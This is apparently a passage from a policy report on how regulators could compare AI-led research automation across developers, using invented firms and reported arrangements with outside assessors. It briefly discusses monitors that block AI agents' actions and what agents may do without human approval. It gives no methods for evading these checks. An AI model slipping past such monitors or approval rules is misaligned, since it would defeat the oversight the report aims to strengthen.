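Epoch AI's list has categories, subcategories and individual tasks. The six categories follow the research cycle: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and engineering plans, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. The running category is divided into monitoring runs in progress, maintaining the hardware, and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch AI's researchers split a task if they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times. They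 decided against sorting tasks by stage of model training, partly because tasks like writing experiment code would have appeared under several stages.

A company could use the list to rate how much of each task AI does, ask staff how much AI speeds up each one, or sort its agents' logs. All companies would use the same task names and rating wording, but each would choose its own records, raters and weights.

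So far, Anthropic has adopted Epoch AI's rating scale, and OpenAI has adopted Epoch AI's categories. If both companies published an AI-led share for each category, readers could at least correct for differences in the mix of work. Suppose Birch and a third invented developer, Cedar, do only building and running.

| | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| AI-led share of building | 50% | 40% |
| AI-led share of running | 20% | 10% |
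| Building as a share of all work | 30% | 90% |
| AI-led share of all work | 29% | 37% |
| AI-led share if building and running count equally | 35% | 25% |

Birch has automated more of each kind of work, and Cedar has the higher overall share only because it does more building, which AI leads more often at both companies. Readers can see this from the breakdown if the two companies' raters are about equally strict.

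Counting every task on the list equally would not be neutral either. Epoch AI's researchers deliberately made finer divisions among tasks that require "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do them. A company that reported the fraction of listed tasks that AI leads would therefore give these tasks more weight than if the researchers had grouped them together.

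Epoch AI also concedes that it's hard to know which tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up sharply. It adds that AI may make some tasks unnecessary. For example, AI systems that communicate in other ways may not need memos of key findings. More seriously, future systems might make progress by methods unlike today's human research, and a list based on human work would then miss most of what mattered.

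Readers can also misunderstand shared terms. AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research, including the 26 percent that it leads. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the larger figure as work on which Claude collaborates with staff. Anyone who added the two figures would get more than 116 percent. A standard could prevent this by requiring a separate figure for each level of AI involvement.

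The shared wording would constrain Alder only a little. Epoch AI's scale sets no number of corrections that separates AI that "leads" a task from AI that "collaborates", so Alder's old and new counting rules are both consistent with it. But if Alder had to report each category separately, its share would probably fall in nearly all of them in the same month. A regulator would then have good reason to suspect that Alder had changed its counting rule, since agents are unlikely to get worse at everything at once.

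### A small common core

Some figures take less judgement to report than an automation share. The table gives Chan and colleagues' ratings of how feasible it is to collect five of them, and the most a regulator could reasonably expect to compare for each.

| Figure | Feasibility | Comparable in |
|---|---|---|
| Computing costs as a share of research spending (capital share) | High | Level |
| Computing power by use | Moderate to high | Level for broad categories, direction for narrow ones |
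| What AI systems may do without approval | Moderate to high | Level, for the written rules |
| Defects in AI's work | Low to moderate | Direction |
| Staff views on AI's usefulness | High | Direction |

Capital share is the easiest to compare because companies already track research spending for their budgets and taxes, and tax rules define research in a standard way. Companies would still have to agree on details, such as how to count owned and rented chips.

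A company's capital share can change even when its research doesn't. If a company spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on everything else, its capital share is 60 percent. If computing prices then fall by a quarter, the share drops to about 53 percent, although the company runs the same experiments with the same staff. A price change that affected every developer would distort each company's trend more than the comparison between companies. Capital share is therefore unusual among these figures, because its level may be easier to interpret than its direction. But a high level doesn't necessarily show that research is automated, since a company can spend heavily on training runs that people designed.

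Chan and colleagues suggest dividing computing power into seven uses: three stages of training, evaluation, experiments, AI that the company runs internally, and AI that it runs for customers. Companies may draw the lines between these differently, so broader categories are much harder to dispute, though they lose detail. Suppose one company puts 20 percent of its computing power in the middle stage of training and 10 percent in the last, while another puts 5 percent in the middle stage and 25 percent in the last. The difference may be only in the labels, and merging the two stages gives 30 percent for both.

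When an agent runs an experiment, one company might log the computing power as an experiment and another as internal AI use. A common core of reporting should include a rule for these cases, because the ambiguity will matter more as agents run more of the experiments.

Permissions may be the best subject for a common question. Every developer could report whether its AI systems may start a large training run, change production code or deploy a model without human approval. The answers would be comparable even if the companies organised their research very differently. But Chan and colleagues warn that written permissions may not match practice, because managers may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them. An auditor could look for such problems by checking a sample of approvals.

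Deciding what counts as a defect requires more judgement. People can usually agree on whether code has a bug, but researchers may disagree for years about whether an analysis is wrong. Companies may also differ in what they count as human review, from a quick glance to a detailed audit.

Anthropic's figure for how often a monitor blocks its agents has a similar weakness. Mint reports that the monitor checks all the agents' actions before they take effect and blocked about one in 47,000 decisions in August. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor blocked over 21,000. A more cautious monitor would have blocked more, even if the agents had behaved identically. The share of actions that the monitor checks is a better figure to compare, once companies agree on what counts as an action.

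Surveys are easy to run, but their results are hard to compare across companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could hire an outside organisation to survey researchers with a standard protocol. That would remove differences in wording, but staff at different companies would still expect different things of AI. People who have used good tools for a year may no longer notice how much the tools help. They may also stop mentioning a task that AI has taken over, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

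A common core could help the regulator notice Alder's rule change indirectly. If Alder's capital share and its agents' use of computing power kept rising in July while its automation share fell from 28 to 22 percent, the regulator would have a reason to ask why. That wouldn't prove Alder had changed its rule, since its agents could have used more computing power but accomplished less.

### Rules for changing a measure

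Companies could also keep their own measures but follow common rules for reporting them. Each company would declare its baseline in advance, publish its method (including what the figures leave out), and give the uncertainty in each result. If it changed the method, it would recalculate its earlier figures.

Anthropic and OpenAI already do some of this. OpenAI listed the data it excluded from its success rates and cautioned that its figures on agent use cover most but not all of that use. Anthropic froze its task list and plans to publish its metrics regularly.

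Recalculation is the most important of these rules for Alder. Suppose Alder goes back to its records and finds that its January share would have been 14 percent under the new rule.

| | January | June | July | July compared with January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Alder reported it | 20% | 28% | 22% | 1.10 times |
| Old rule throughout | 20% | 28% | 31% | 1.55 times |
| New rule throughout | 14% | 20% | 22% | 1.57 times |

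Alder's reports mix the two rules, which makes the rise look small. If either rule is applied consistently, Alder has passed 1.5 times its baseline and has to notify the regulator. It can keep the new rule, but it gets no advantage from when it made the change.

A company can recalculate only if it has kept enough of its old records. If Alder's January records don't show how often people corrected the AI, Alder can't apply the new rule to them. A company that uses an AI model as its rater should keep a sample of old tasks for each new model to rate again. The tasks that Anthropic drew from July's records could be that sample.

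A company could still try ten counting rules in private and adopt whichever showed the slowest growth, and its recalculated history would be consistent. Regulators could make this much less attractive by applying the old rule to existing duties for a year after any change and requiring the company to publish both series during that time. Banning changes would be a mistake, because Chan and colleagues expect any set of measures to need updating as people learn which effects of automation matter most.

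The rule on uncertainty has to cover more than sampling error. If Alder rated 15,000 randomly chosen tasks, the sampling error on its July result of 31 percent would be less than one percentage point, but the choice between its two counting rules changes the result by nine points. Alder should therefore report that AI led between 22 and 31 percent of the work, depending on how many corrections the counting rule allows.

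Rules like these let a regulator compare the direction of change across companies, and they make each company's growth figures much more trustworthy. The regulator still couldn't tell whether Alder had automated more than Birch.

### What the companies ask for

Anthropic wants other developers to join in. According to Business Today, it says that they could publish comparable measurements regularly.

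OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, proposing a federal law that would require companies to publish reports on how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement, its term for AI development that AI itself accelerates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop methods for measuring that progress. Developers would share their own measurements with the center, and assessors certified by the center would periodically evaluate them using its methods. Companies could therefore keep their own measures while the government built a common way to check them.

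OpenAI also wants developers to start on shared standards before Congress acts. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer calls monitoring of AI systems the most urgent place to begin (Lehane, 2026). He would apply mandatory safety rules only to the few well-resourced companies that develop the most capable systems.

Companies rarely ask for more regulation of themselves, so these requests deserve some credit. But a company that helps write a standard can shape it to fit the records it already keeps. Requiring everyone to publish an automation index would create little extra work for Anthropic, and requiring success rates would create little for OpenAI. This is a good reason for a government body to choose the common parts.

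A central body would need time to set a common measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for listing obligations that have to be met in order without stating their prerequisites. Comparable transparency reports are one of those obligations, and companies can't write them until somebody has settled what to compare and how. OpenAI does say that the center it proposes should take on new duties gradually, as it gets the staff and money for them. Rules on baselines and recalculation could start sooner, because they don't depend on a common measure.

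### Assessors who work at several companies

An outside assessor can convert between the measures that different companies use. Suppose one developer reports an automation share of 60 percent and another reports 15 percent. The assessor picks 200 tasks at random from each and applies a single counting rule, which gives 30 percent for the first developer and 20 percent for the second. A regulator can then multiply the first developer's figures by 0.5 and the second's by about 1.3 to put them on roughly the same scale, until either company changes its method.

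Samples of 200 tasks are barely large enough for this comparison. The difference of 10 percentage points has a 95 percent margin of error of about eight points, so the regulator could be fairly confident that the first company had automated more, but wouldn't know how much more. With 800 tasks from each company, the margin would shrink to about four points. Rating 1,600 tasks would take a lot of work, but far less than making both companies rebuild their measures.

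By the end of November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had brought in assessors, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, but these limits should matter little for counting automated tasks.

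Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions. Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI instead presents it as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as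 signatories. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Each company can still choose a different evaluator and method, so the pledge doesn't by itself make any figures comparable.

Precautions that protect trade secrets make it harder for METR to translate between Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures, even though it now works with both companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team at Anthropic works in isolation, and that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Colleagues assessing OpenAI presumably can't either.

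Separate teams could still apply the same rule if they first rated the same few hundred tasks and settled their differences. Because the tasks would be invented, this exercise would reveal nothing about either company.

Assessors also have to be independent enough for people to trust their results. Reuters reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A company that could pick a lenient evaluator would look less automated than its rivals. Two California bills address parts of this problem. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified assessors, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence requirements. Both had passed the legislature when Lehane endorsed them in September.

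Audits usually have a narrower scope. OpenAI wants Congress to build on three state measures, including Illinois's SB 315, and to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would check whether a company complied with safety requirements and followed its own safety framework. Such an audit could confirm that Alder had declared its baseline, published its method and recalculated its history. It wouldn't show how Alder's share compared with Birch's unless the auditor also applied a common counting rule.

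An annual audit might also come too late. If Alder changed its rule in July without telling anyone, an auditor who arrived the following spring would discover the missed notification months after it was due. An embedded assessor could notice within weeks, because Alder would have stopped counting tasks like those it had counted as AI-led in June. The assessor could rate the June and July tasks by the old rule and read the internal messages about why Alder had changed it.

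Whether the regulator would hear about a change of method in time depends on the assessor's rights. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments. An assessor who needed Alder's approval to publish might have to wait until the notification no longer mattered. A law that relied on assessors should therefore let them report such a change directly to the regulator, even while they and the company still disagree about what can be published.
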